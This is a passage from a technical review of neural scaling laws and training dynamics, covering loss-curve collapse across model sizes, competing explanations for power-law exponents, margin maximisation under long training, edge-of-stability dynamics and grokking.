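This rescaling makes every curve end at 1, but the rest of the curves also coincided, which is the scaling collapse. At a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves differed from each other about as much as the reducible loss differed between runs of the same model with different random seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between rescaled curves were smaller than those between seeds for up to the last half of training, which Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse.

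Loss curves from models of different sizes can agree better than those from repeated runs of one model, because a run's random fluctuations persist and dividing its curve by its own final value mostly cancels them. If a run's reducible loss is 2% above average late in training and still 1.9% above average at the end, the division leaves a deviation of only 0.1%. Noise that arises after the point of comparison doesn't cancel, but there is little of it when the learning rate is small.

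The collapse is also sensitive to mistakes in scaling. Qiu and colleagues trained seven-layer fully connected networks on an artificial task, once with µP and once with the same learning rate at every width. The collapse disappeared with the constant rate, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical.

In the chess experiment, the compute-optimal number of tokens grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.02. Raising this exponent to 1.2 also separated the curves, although it made the final losses only slightly worse. Because the loss changes little near the optimum, the shape of the curves may be a better guide to the right exponent than the final losses.

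### Where the common curve comes from

The formula for the loss predicts this behaviour if it also holds at every moment within a run. Qiu and colleagues found that it does so quite well when the learning rate is constant, leaving out the first billion tokens. Write $\mu$ for the data exponent $\beta$, as they do, and let $r = \alpha/\mu$. The condition for the best division of compute then says that, at the end of training, the data term is $r$ times the model term:

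$$\frac{B}{D^{\mu}} = r\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

After a fraction $x$ of the run, the model has seen $xD$ tokens, so its data term is larger by a factor of $x^{-\mu}$. The model term is the same throughout. Dividing the reducible loss at that point by its final value gives

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}\,A/N^{\alpha} + A/N^{\alpha}}{r\,A/N^{\alpha} + A/N^{\alpha}} = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

At any given fraction of training, the ratio of the reducible loss to its final value does not depend on the model's size. With the refitted constants for language models, $\mu$ is 0.366 and $r$ is 0.95, so a run of any size has a reducible loss 1.64 times its final value after a tenth of training and 1.14 times at the halfway point. Training every model for, say, three times its optimal number of tokens changes $r$ to another constant, so those curves also coincide with one another.

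The same calculation shows why the curves no longer collapse when the scaling is wrong. If data grow too fast, the data term becomes a smaller share of the final loss in larger models. When the data term is half the size of the model term, $\ell$ is 1.44 after a tenth of training instead of 1.64. Larger models' curves therefore lie lower, as Qiu and colleagues observed.

Real training runs lower the learning rate as they go, so their loss curves are no longer sums of power laws. Qiu and colleagues model the effect of gradient noise to explain why these curves still collapse. Late in training, this noise raises the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient, so lowering the learning rate removes some of this excess.

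The measured ratio of gradient variance to reducible loss depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly on model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies all the curves by about the same factor at each point in training, so they still coincide. With one fitted constant, the theoretical model predicted the image transformers' loss for several schedules, sizes and lengths of training. However, the derivation assumes that the curvature of the loss changes slowly. It also doesn't explain why the gradient variance depends on the reducible loss, when in theory it should depend on the total loss.

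### Why a width limit drifts and this one doesn't

Vyas and colleagues found that a network follows the infinite-width loss curve for a while, after which its loss is higher than the curve. The formula with the refitted constants illustrates this. A model with 70 billion parameters has a model term of 0.08, which is the loss added by its finite size. After 1.2 billion tokens, its data term is 1.0, so finite size accounts for a small part of the reducible loss. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term has fallen to 0.075, and finite size accounts for more than half of the reducible loss.

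This is only approximate, because the formula adds the same amount of loss for limited model size throughout training, whereas Vyas and colleagues found almost no difference between models of different widths at the start.

When model and data grow together along the compute-optimal path, both terms shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays at $r$. The finite-size effect therefore remains a constant share of the reducible loss, about half with these constants. Larger models get no closer to an infinitely wide network trained on the same data, relative to their reducible loss. This constant share is why the rescaled curves can agree from beginning to end.

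Qiu and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that compute-optimal training generally has a joint limit in model size and data. That seems reasonable for the loss, but comparing models' individual answers and internal signals along the compute-optimal path, as Vyas and colleagues did across widths, would make the case much stronger.

### Collapse in larger language models

The models in these experiments were small and trained without weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues tested the collapse under more realistic conditions, with width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay all changing together. They found that the shape of the rescaled curve depends on the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the timescale of the optimizer AdamW, so the curves collapse only if all three are the same at every size.

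The timescale measures how long an update continues to affect the weights. Since weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, an update fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Dividing by the total number of steps $T$ gives

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the run has 100,000 steps, updates fade over about 10,000 steps, so $\tau$ is 0.1. Earlier work by the same group found that the best $\tau$ depends only on the number of tokens per parameter. A developer who fixes that ratio and tunes $\tau$ well will therefore get the collapse without aiming for it. The models in Meta's Llama 2 family differ from one another in both tokens per parameter and $\tau$, and their curves don't collapse.

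Bergsma and colleagues then trained their own family of models, Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. At 80 tokens per parameter, the curves coincided closely. At 20, they differed slightly at the start, probably because warmup took up different shares of the runs. At 234, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training. Their loss on the training text fell more than expected, while their loss on other text matched the prediction. The largest Celerity model has about a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, so the collapse remains untested at the scale of the largest runs.

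Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they divided by the total final loss without subtracting an irreducible part, and found that this gave the best match. The sum of power laws doesn't predict this. With the refitted constants, a constant learning rate and 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 111 million parameters would be 6.8% above its final loss at the halfway point, and one with 3.3 billion would be 2.9% above. The Celerity runs used different text and a decaying learning rate, so these figures don't apply to them directly. Still, one study got its best collapse by subtracting the irreducible loss and the other by subtracting nothing, so collapse is not yet a reliable way to measure that loss.

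Comparing a run's loss curve with a smaller model's can reveal problems early. In the first attempt at a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the training loss visibly rose only after 90% of the run, but the comparison showed that the problem had begun at about 60%, when training restarted on a new allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss. Bergsma and colleagues also used the common curve to predict final losses from partial runs. This let them identify a nearly optimal weight decay after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion.

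### Steps and batch size

The formula uses the total number of tokens, but the loss also depends on whether a run processes them in many small batches or fewer large ones. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a law with separate terms for model size, number of steps and batch size. Studies of model size and data normally need a well-chosen batch size for every run. This law can also be fitted to runs with a poorly chosen batch size, so it needs considerably fewer runs.

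The batch size can also change during a run. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) starts from a bound on the loss for convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys. Neural-network losses aren't convex, but *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu et al., 2026) reports that training soon behaves as if they were, and that laws built on this idea extrapolate to runs up to 80 times as long and models up to 70 times as large.

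In the bound, gradient noise at step $t$ adds to the final loss in proportion to $w_t/B_t$, where $B_t$ is the batch size and

$$w_t = \frac{\eta_t^2}{\text{sum of the learning rates still to come}}$$

Minimizing the total for a fixed number of tokens makes the batch size proportional to $\sqrt{w_t}$. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the best batch size is constant. If the learning rate stays constant for 80% of the run and then falls to zero, the batch should grow during the constant part from 0.56 to 1.67 times its average size, then stay at that size while the learning rate falls.

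This schedule doesn't depend on model size or peak learning rate, so the same relative schedule applies throughout a family of models. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, such schedules saved 6 to 15% of compute. Li and colleagues report that these schedules also preserve supercollapse.

Runs with different learning-rate schedules can have nearly the same loss curve if their effective learning rates match. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports runs of a billion-parameter model in which the learning rate rose or fell linearly, with the size of the weights adjusted to give the same effective learning rate at each step as in a run with a constant learning rate. Their loss curves differed from that run's by 0.002 on average. These runs used a single model, so they don't show what happens as models grow, but they suggest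 that a scaling rule should control the effective learning rate and not just the nominal one.

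## Why does the loss follow a power law, and where should it stop?

Under a power law, making a model ten times larger divides its reducible loss by the same factor, whether it starts at a million parameters or a trillion. This is unusual; an exponential curve, for instance, falls mostly around one particular size. Huang and Deng describe the mechanism behind scaling laws as still under investigation. There are at least four competing explanations, which imply different exponents and different points where the power law ends. The total loss must level off at the irreducible loss in any case, so the question is whether the reducible loss stops following the power law before then.

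### Filling in a surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), and later Bahri and colleagues (2021), start from geometry. A photograph has many pixels, but natural photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie close to a surface of some lower dimension $d$, called the data manifold. Suppose a network with $N$ parameters divides this surface into about $N$ regions and fits the target with a flat piece on each. The side of a region is then about $N^{-1/d}$. A flat piece misses a smooth target by an amount proportional to the square of its side, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error:

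$$L \propto \left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

With $D$ training examples in place of $N$ regions, the same argument gives a loss proportional to $D^{-4/d}$. Halving the side of the regions divides the loss by 16, but this takes 4 times as many regions in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

The refitted model-size exponent for language, 0.348, would correspond to a surface of about 11 dimensions, while Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of about 0.075 would correspond to 53. Much of the difference may be due to the irreducible loss, which only the newer formula includes. Any exponent corresponds to some dimension $d$, so this explanation predicts an exponent only if someone measures $d$ separately.

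It is also unclear whether language has such a surface. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious manifold. A network turns these tokens into lists of continuous numbers, which may lie near a surface, but the dimension of that surface would depend partly on the network and wouldn't be known before training.

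In the derivation, the power law continues as long as the surface stays smooth. If the data set is fixed, though, a larger model stops helping once it has about as many regions as there are examples. The exponent could also change at finer scales, because the number of dimensions can depend on the scale. For example, a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional until the regions are as small as its thickness, and then it looks three-dimensional.

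### Learning the largest patterns first

In the lazy regime, each pattern of error shrinks at a speed set by its eigenvalue, and this alone can produce a power law. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) and Paquette and colleagues (2024) study models of this kind. Number the patterns from fastest to slowest, let pattern $k$ have an eigenvalue proportional to $k^{-b}$, and let its share of the initial loss be proportional to $k^{-a}$. After time $t$, training has removed roughly the patterns with $k$ below $t^{1/b}$. Adding up the rest gives

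$$L(t) \propto \sum_{k>t^{1/b}} k^{-a} \propto t^{-(a-1)/b}$$

A model with $N$ features can represent only about $N$ patterns, so even after unlimited training its loss is proportional to $N^{-(a-1)}$. If the number of patterns is finite, the loss follows a power law in training time until training reaches the last pattern, then falls exponentially.

Feature learning can improve the time exponent. In a two-layer linear network, the first layer learns at a speed that depends on the output weights, so it speeds up as they grow. How long this continues depends on the target. On an easy task, the weights needed to fit more and more patterns approach a finite total size, so the speed-up stops and the exponent stays the same. On a hard task, where $a$ is less than $b+1$, they grow without bound. If the lazy exponent is $r=(a-1)/b$, a rough calculation for this network gives a new exponent of

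$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

With $a=1.5$ and $b=2$, the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so halving the loss takes about 6 times as much training instead of 16 times. For very hard tasks, with $r$ close to zero, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent.

These models can be made to agree with the fitted laws for language, but that is a weak test because they have two free parameters, $a$ and $b$, to match two fitted exponents. Measuring $a$ and $b$ beforehand is difficult in a network that learns features, because its eigenvalues change during training. For this reason, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider theories with fixed features a limited guide to language models. Most of the solvable models also use squared loss, which Barkeshli and colleagues regard as rather far from next-token prediction.

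### Many skills, most of them rare

Michaud and colleagues (2023) suppose that prediction consists of many separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. One skill might be closing a bracket, and another knowing the capital of a particular country. The model learns the most useful skills first. Let the $k$th most common skill be needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let each missing skill cost the same amount of loss whenever it is needed. After the model has learned $n$ skills, the remaining loss is

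$$L(n) \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha = 0.5$, a model that has learned the 100 most common skills still has 7.6% of the initial reducible loss, and one that has learned the 10,000 most common has 0.77%. The loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once, because each skill contributes so little.

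If every skill takes the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the model-size exponent is $\alpha$. Data work differently. If a model has to see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it, $D$ tokens are enough for skills up to about $k = D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, which gives a data exponent of

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

This relation can be tested because it requires the data exponent to be smaller than the model-size exponent. The refit of the Chinchilla runs gives a model-size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published come closer, with a data exponent of 0.28 against a predicted 0.254. Failing this test might only mean that rare skills don't take the same resources to learn as common ones.

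The measured exponents are uncertain too. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law with no irreducible-loss term to the losses of Pythia models. When Barkeshli and colleagues included that term, the exponent nearly doubled and the fit improved greatly. Theorists have proved versions of the skills argument for several artificial tasks, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, but in ordinary text it is hard to say what counts as one skill.

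The power law breaks down as the model runs out of skills to learn. If there are $K$ skills in total and the model has learned $n$ of them, the remaining loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}-K^{-\alpha}$, so the curve bends downward well before $n$ reaches $K$. At $\alpha=0.5$, a model that has learned a quarter of the skills has half the loss that the unbounded power law gives. If there is always a rarer skill to learn, the power law continues indefinitely.

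### More concepts than dimensions

A network of width $m$ represents each concept as a direction in an $m$-dimensional space. Only $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than $m$ concepts must let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Liu, Liu and Gore, studies the resulting error with a toy network that compresses many features into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. They control the amount of superposition with weight decay, which they can make negative so that the weights grow.

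Without superposition, the toy network stores only the most common features and drops the rest. The loss is then the sum over missing skills again, with width in place of $n$, and its exponent depends on the feature frequencies. With strong superposition, every feature gets a direction and the loss comes from overlaps. For a direction chosen at random, the squares of its components along $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average square is $1/m$. The loss is proportional to the squared overlap:

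$$L \propto \frac1m$$

The exponent no longer depends on the feature frequencies, unless they are very uneven. In the toy experiments, it stayed near 1 whether the frequencies fell linearly, exponentially or as a power law.

Liu and colleagues measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of language models (OPT, Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia). In the Chinchilla runs, parameter count grew as width to the power 2.52, and multiplying 2.52 by the refitted exponent for parameter count, 0.348, gives a second estimate of 0.88. Both estimates are near 1, but larger models in these families also tend to be deeper, so some of the gains attributed to width may have come from depth. A later fit with separate terms gave exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth.

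This source of error has a natural end. For $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

which is close to $1/m$ while $n$ is much larger than $m$ and reaches zero when they are equal. Liu and colleagues treat each token as one feature, a mapping they themselves call naive. On that reading, the error due to overlap could disappear when width equals vocabulary size. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and for a network of width 12,288 the smallest possible overlap is already 24% below $1/m$. If the features are concepts instead of tokens, there are probably many more of them and the end is further away. Errors due to limited depth or training would remain in either case.

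### Are the exponents the same for all language models?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the superposition argument to a whole law, with $m$ for width and $\ell$ for depth:

$$L = E + u\,m^{-1} + v\,\ell^{-1} + w\,D^{-1/3}$$

$E$ is again the irreducible loss, and the coefficients $u$, $v$ and $w$ depend on the data and the architecture.

The depth term follows if layers make partly independent corrections whose errors average out. If the layers instead traced out a smooth path, as in one of the infinite-depth limits, the error would fall as $1/\ell^3$. The measurements fit averaging better.

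The data term comes from training time. The softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, makes the gradient very small as predictions approach a nearly certain answer. Under gradient flow, an exponent of one third means the gradient shrinks as the square of the reducible loss, so halving this loss makes the gradient four times smaller. When every batch is new, data grows in proportion to training time, so the reducible loss falls with data at the same exponent.

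Since a transformer of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, the best shape keeps the ratio of width to depth fixed. Width and depth then both grow as $N^{1/3}$, so the model-size exponent is also one third. Dividing compute optimally gives a loss proportional to $C^{-1/6}$. Halving the reducible loss should therefore take 64 times as much compute, which is reasonably close to the factor of 49 from the refitted constants.

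The agreement is impressive for a formula with no free exponents, but the Chinchilla results were public years before the formula. Liu and Gore also exclude runs with too little training from their Chinchilla fit, because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. Pythia covers a limited range of sizes. In Farseer, another family they use, width and depth grow in strict proportion, so the two terms can't be separated using its losses.

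### Power laws without power laws in the data

The spectrum and skills arguments both assume a power law in the data and derive the loss's power law from it. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data needs a power law by training two-layer transformers on random walks. They joined 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links, let a walker move along a randomly chosen link at each step, and had the transformer predict the next point. Neither the frequencies of the points nor those of the moves follow a power law, and the correlation between steps decays exponentially with the distance between them.

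The loss still followed a power law quite closely, with exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fit was 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit for data, and 7 times smaller for model size. This comparison is a modest test, since many other curves could look like a power law over a limited range. Even so, power-law loss curves are weak evidence that the data contain a power law.

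Averaging is one simple source of a power law. A program that only counted how often each move occurs would have an expected excess loss proportional to $1/D$, because the random error in a frequency estimated from $D$ observations shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$ and the excess loss depends on the square of that error. The transformer's data exponent was 0.75 rather than 1, so counting alone doesn't explain it.

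Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data steadily more like language. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. More complex text came from small transformers trained on real web pages.

| Training text | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

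On real text, the model-size exponent was about 0.5 with µP and 0.35 with the standard scaling, although those experiments also differed in batch size and the length of the text samples. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the exponents don't depend on the data.

They also allow a rough check of superposition. The real-text models with standard scaling all had two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048, and most of their parameters were in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. That table grows in proportion to the width, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width. A loss proportional to $1/m$ would give a model-size exponent between 0.5 and 1, but the fitted values ranged from about 0.29 to 0.46. Liu and Gore could answer that these models are too small for their formula to apply.

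### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to predicting an exponent for natural language in advance. Their idea is that more data let a model use words from further back. Tokens that are $n$ places apart are correlated, and the strength of the correlation falls roughly as $n^{-\kappa}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise in this correlation has a size of about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can only learn to use the connection if it stands out from the noise, which is true up to a distance of about

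$$n^{*} \propto D^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict. If the best possible loss with $n$ earlier tokens approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$, substituting $n^{*}$ for $n$ gives a reducible loss proportional to

$$D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$$

This assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance $n^{*}$, so that only the distance limits it. The two datasets in the table are short stories written by language models and articles from Wikipedia.

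| | $\gamma$ | $\kappa$ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Transformers trained on increasing amounts of each dataset followed these slopes well. The range of measured exponents overlapped the prediction for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 data points on TinyStories and for all 8 on WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust any number to match the loss curves.

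The prediction still depends partly on training. Counting words is enough to find $\kappa$, but $\gamma$ comes from the losses of trained models at different positions in the text. Other kinds of model, including one that counts matching passages, gave consistent values, so $\gamma$ seems to be a property of the text.

A more serious limitation is that the largest data sets let the models use only a few tens of earlier tokens. Doubling that distance takes about 3.4 times as much data on TinyStories. On WikiText, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so under the theory the exponent could change once models can use longer passages. The power law also ends at a model's maximum context length.

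Cagnetta and colleagues also compare rescaled losses without subtracting a floor, which is reasonable if the floor is small over the range they tested. But Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor can lower a fitted exponent by more than half. The predicted exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are best read as slopes over the tested range, and they don't directly contradict exponents of a third or a half from fits that include a floor.

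Cagnetta and colleagues' result has the strongest support from advance predictions, though only for limited data at small scale. Superposition comes next, because geometry alone fixes its exponent. The manifold, spectrum and skills arguments each predict nothing without an additional measurement, which is difficult to make for language.

### If the data or the architecture changes

The explanations give different advice to a developer who wants the loss to fall faster.

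| Explanation | Effect of different data | Effect of a different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Fewer dimensions give a larger exponent | Little, unless the network fits smooth targets more accurately |
| Spectrum of patterns | Changes the exponent | Can change the exponent, because it determines the features |
| Rare skills | More even frequencies change the exponent or break the power law | Cheaper skills lower the loss but leave the exponent alone |
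| Strong superposition | Changes the coefficient, unless a few features dominate | Changes the coefficient while concepts still have to overlap |
| Distance of usable context | Changes the exponent | None among deep networks that learn quickly within that distance |

The disagreement is sharpest about data. If common skills crowd out rare ones, a developer could select training text in which the rare ones appear more often. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who achieved better than power-law scaling by selecting data carefully. Liu and Gore argue that better data mainly lowers the coefficients. Even so, with a compute exponent of one sixth, removing 10% of the reducible loss at every size saves nearly half the compute needed to reach a given loss.

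Cagnetta and colleagues leave open the possibility that a different architecture could beat the exponents they derive. Convolutional networks learned an artificial language with a hierarchical grammar from less data than transformers needed, because convolutional networks apply the same computation at every position. Whether anything similar works for real text is unknown, and finding out would require comparing designs over a wide range of sizes. If a new design raised the compute exponent from one sixth to one fifth, and both designs started from the same loss, its reducible loss would be only 7% lower than the old design's after a tenfold increase in compute, and 26% lower after a ten-thousandfold increase.

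## What happens when training continues on a fixed set of data?

The infinite-width theorems cover a fixed period of training, and the scaling laws mostly describe runs on fresh data. In another limit, the network's size and its data stay fixed while the number of passes over the data goes to infinity. With the usual classification losses, the weights keep growing even after the network gets every training example right, and its decisions keep changing, though more and more slowly.

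### A classifier whose weights never settle

A linear classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of two classes according to the sign of $w\cdot x$. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and suppose the data are separable, which means that some $w$ gets every training example right. The logistic loss on an example is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right)$$

If $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive for every example, doubling $w$ doubles each of these values and so lowers the loss. No finite $w$ therefore minimizes the loss, and gradient descent makes $w$ longer forever.

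However, the predicted class depends only on the direction of $w$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. The loss has no term for this distance. The bias arises because, once an example is well on the right side, its contribution to the gradient is about $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. Suppose $w$ has length 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. Their contributions are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-20}$, so the nearer example counts about 22,000 times as much. Later steps therefore depend almost entirely on the nearest examples and turn the boundary away from them.

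One example in one dimension shows how fast the weights grow. If $dw/dt = e^{-w}$ and $w$ starts at 0, then $w = \ln(1+t)$ and the loss is $1/(1+t)$. For separable data in general, Soudry and colleagues found

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction and $\rho$ stays bounded for almost every data set. Dividing by $\ln t$ shows that the direction of $w$ differs from its limit by an amount proportional to $1/\ln t$.

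| Steps | $1/t$ (loss) | $1/\ln t$ (distance from the final direction) |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| A million | 0.000001 | 0.072 |
| A trillion | 0.000000000001 | 0.036 |

Halving the distance to the theorem's limit requires squaring the number of steps. Instella-MoE's 423,000-step run would have to continue to about 180 billion steps. No real run comes close to the limit, but the theorem predicts a slow drift towards it, which experiments can detect.

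Soudry and colleagues saw signs of this drift in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs.

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the network was getting better at classifying. As the weights $w$ grow in length, the network becomes more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, and the loss on a wrong answer grows in proportion to that length. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have missed most of the improvement.

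The limit also depends on the optimizer. Momentum and random batches didn't change the final direction in these experiments, but in a small two-dimensional example, Adam had not approached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. Most language models are trained with variants of Adam, so we can't use the theorem to predict which solution they would approach.

### The same drift in deep networks

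*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases has this property. Scaling up the weights of such a network enlarges its output without changing any decision, so it makes sense to track the normalized margin, which is the smallest value of $y$ times the output on any training example, divided by the $L$th power of the weight vector's length.

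Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin (the KKT conditions). This result is weaker than the one for linear classifiers, which have a single maximum-margin direction and converge to it from any starting point. A deep network can have many KKT points, some with smaller margins than others, so the direction its weights approach depends on how it trained before it fitted the data.

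The normalized margin again grows slowly. On MNIST, a convolutional network's margin had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Lyu and Li then raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which brought the margin to 0.0012 and the loss below $10^{-800}$. Longer training also made the networks noticeably harder to fool with small changes to the image.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because their normalization layers, biases and residual connections all break the scaling property. A residual block, for example, adds a term that grows with the weights to one that doesn't.

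In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a more specific pattern, neural collapse, in image classifiers that they kept training long after the training error reached zero. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all training images of a class shrink towards a single point. The points for the different classes become equally far from their common centre and from one another, and the output weights line up with them. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class points, measured from the centre, is $-1/(K-1)$, so ten classes lie about 96° apart. This arrangement makes sense as a maximum-margin solution, since no other placement of equally long vectors keeps the closest pair further apart.

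A language model can't reach this arrangement exactly if its vocabulary is much larger than its width, because $K$ such points need at least $K-1$ dimensions. In the largest version of GPT-2, the vocabulary is about 31 times the width. Language also isn't quite separable, because the same opening words can continue in different ways. Even a model that has memorized its training text therefore still has some loss.

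### The edge of stability

The theorems on margins assume gradient flow or small learning rates. Whether that is realistic depends on the curvature of the loss. For the loss $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, which has curvature $S$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\eta S)\,x_k$$

The steps shrink $x$ only if $1-\eta S$ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive $S$ means

$$S < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

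With a learning rate of 0.02, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 100. At a curvature of 110, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.2, and after 50 steps $x$ is about 9,100 times its original size.

In a network the curvature differs between directions, and the quadratic predicts that training is stable only while the largest curvature, the sharpness, stays below $2/\eta$. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks of many kinds with gradient descent on the full data set and found that the sharpness tends to keep rising until it reaches this threshold. When it crosses the threshold, the weights begin to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic predicts, and the loss jumps. But training doesn't diverge. The sharpness stays close to $2/\eta$, and the loss falls over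 long stretches even though it often rises from one step to the next.

In a VGG image network, this takes training far from gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues followed the gradient flow numerically and found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The threshold at that rate is 12.5, so the actual run trained in regions where the sharpness was less than a hundredth of its peak along the flow.

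Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. In the infinitely wide lazy limit, it stays at its initial value. Training in that limit therefore doesn't show the edge of stability unless the learning rate is too large from the beginning.

### Following the average path

The quadratic can't explain why the sharpness stops rising, because its curvature is constant. Let the curvature depend on a second parameter $v$, so that the loss is $\tfrac12 S(v)\,x^2$. The gradient with respect to $v$ is then

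$$\tfrac12\,x^2\,S'(v)$$

If $x$ bounces between positive and negative values, it averages zero but $x^2$ has a positive average. Each bounce pushes $v$ towards lower curvature, and larger bounces push it more. Too much curvature causes oscillation, which then lowers the curvature. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analysed a simple function of this sort in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* and explained why its final sharpness lies just below $2/\eta$.

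Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this feedback into an equation for the average path of a real network, which they call a central flow. When only one direction is unstable, it reads

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\,\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the smoothed position of the weights and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation. Below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero, so the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, $\sigma^2$ takes the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further, so it does not need to be fitted to data. The same approach works when several directions are unstable at once, and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

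In a vision transformer, the distance between the real weights and the central flow stayed small throughout, while the distance to gradient flow kept growing. Gradient flow is accurate until the sharpness first reaches $2/\eta$, and from then on it leaves out a force that acts for the rest of the time at the edge. For a deep network this matters in the long run too, because the region it settles in decides which of the many possible end points it drifts towards. (With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops late in training, so the final drift itself may well be stable.)

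The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the tests use small networks and full batches. With random batches, larger steps and smaller batches lower the sharpness, but it doesn't settle at a value that anyone can compute from the settings. Nobody has yet derived a central flow for the kind of training that produces language models.

### Grokking

In grokking, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo a prime number, where only the remainder after division by that prime counts. The networks first solved all the training problems but almost none of the others. After much more training on the same problems, they solved the others too.

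One explanation is a change from lazy to feature-learning training, which Lyu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both developed in 2024. If the initial weights or the output scale are large, the network first fits the training answers in the lazy regime, using random features that help little on unseen problems. Once the answers fit, the error that drives training is small, so the weights move slowly, but eventually the hidden layers learn features that suit the arithmetic.

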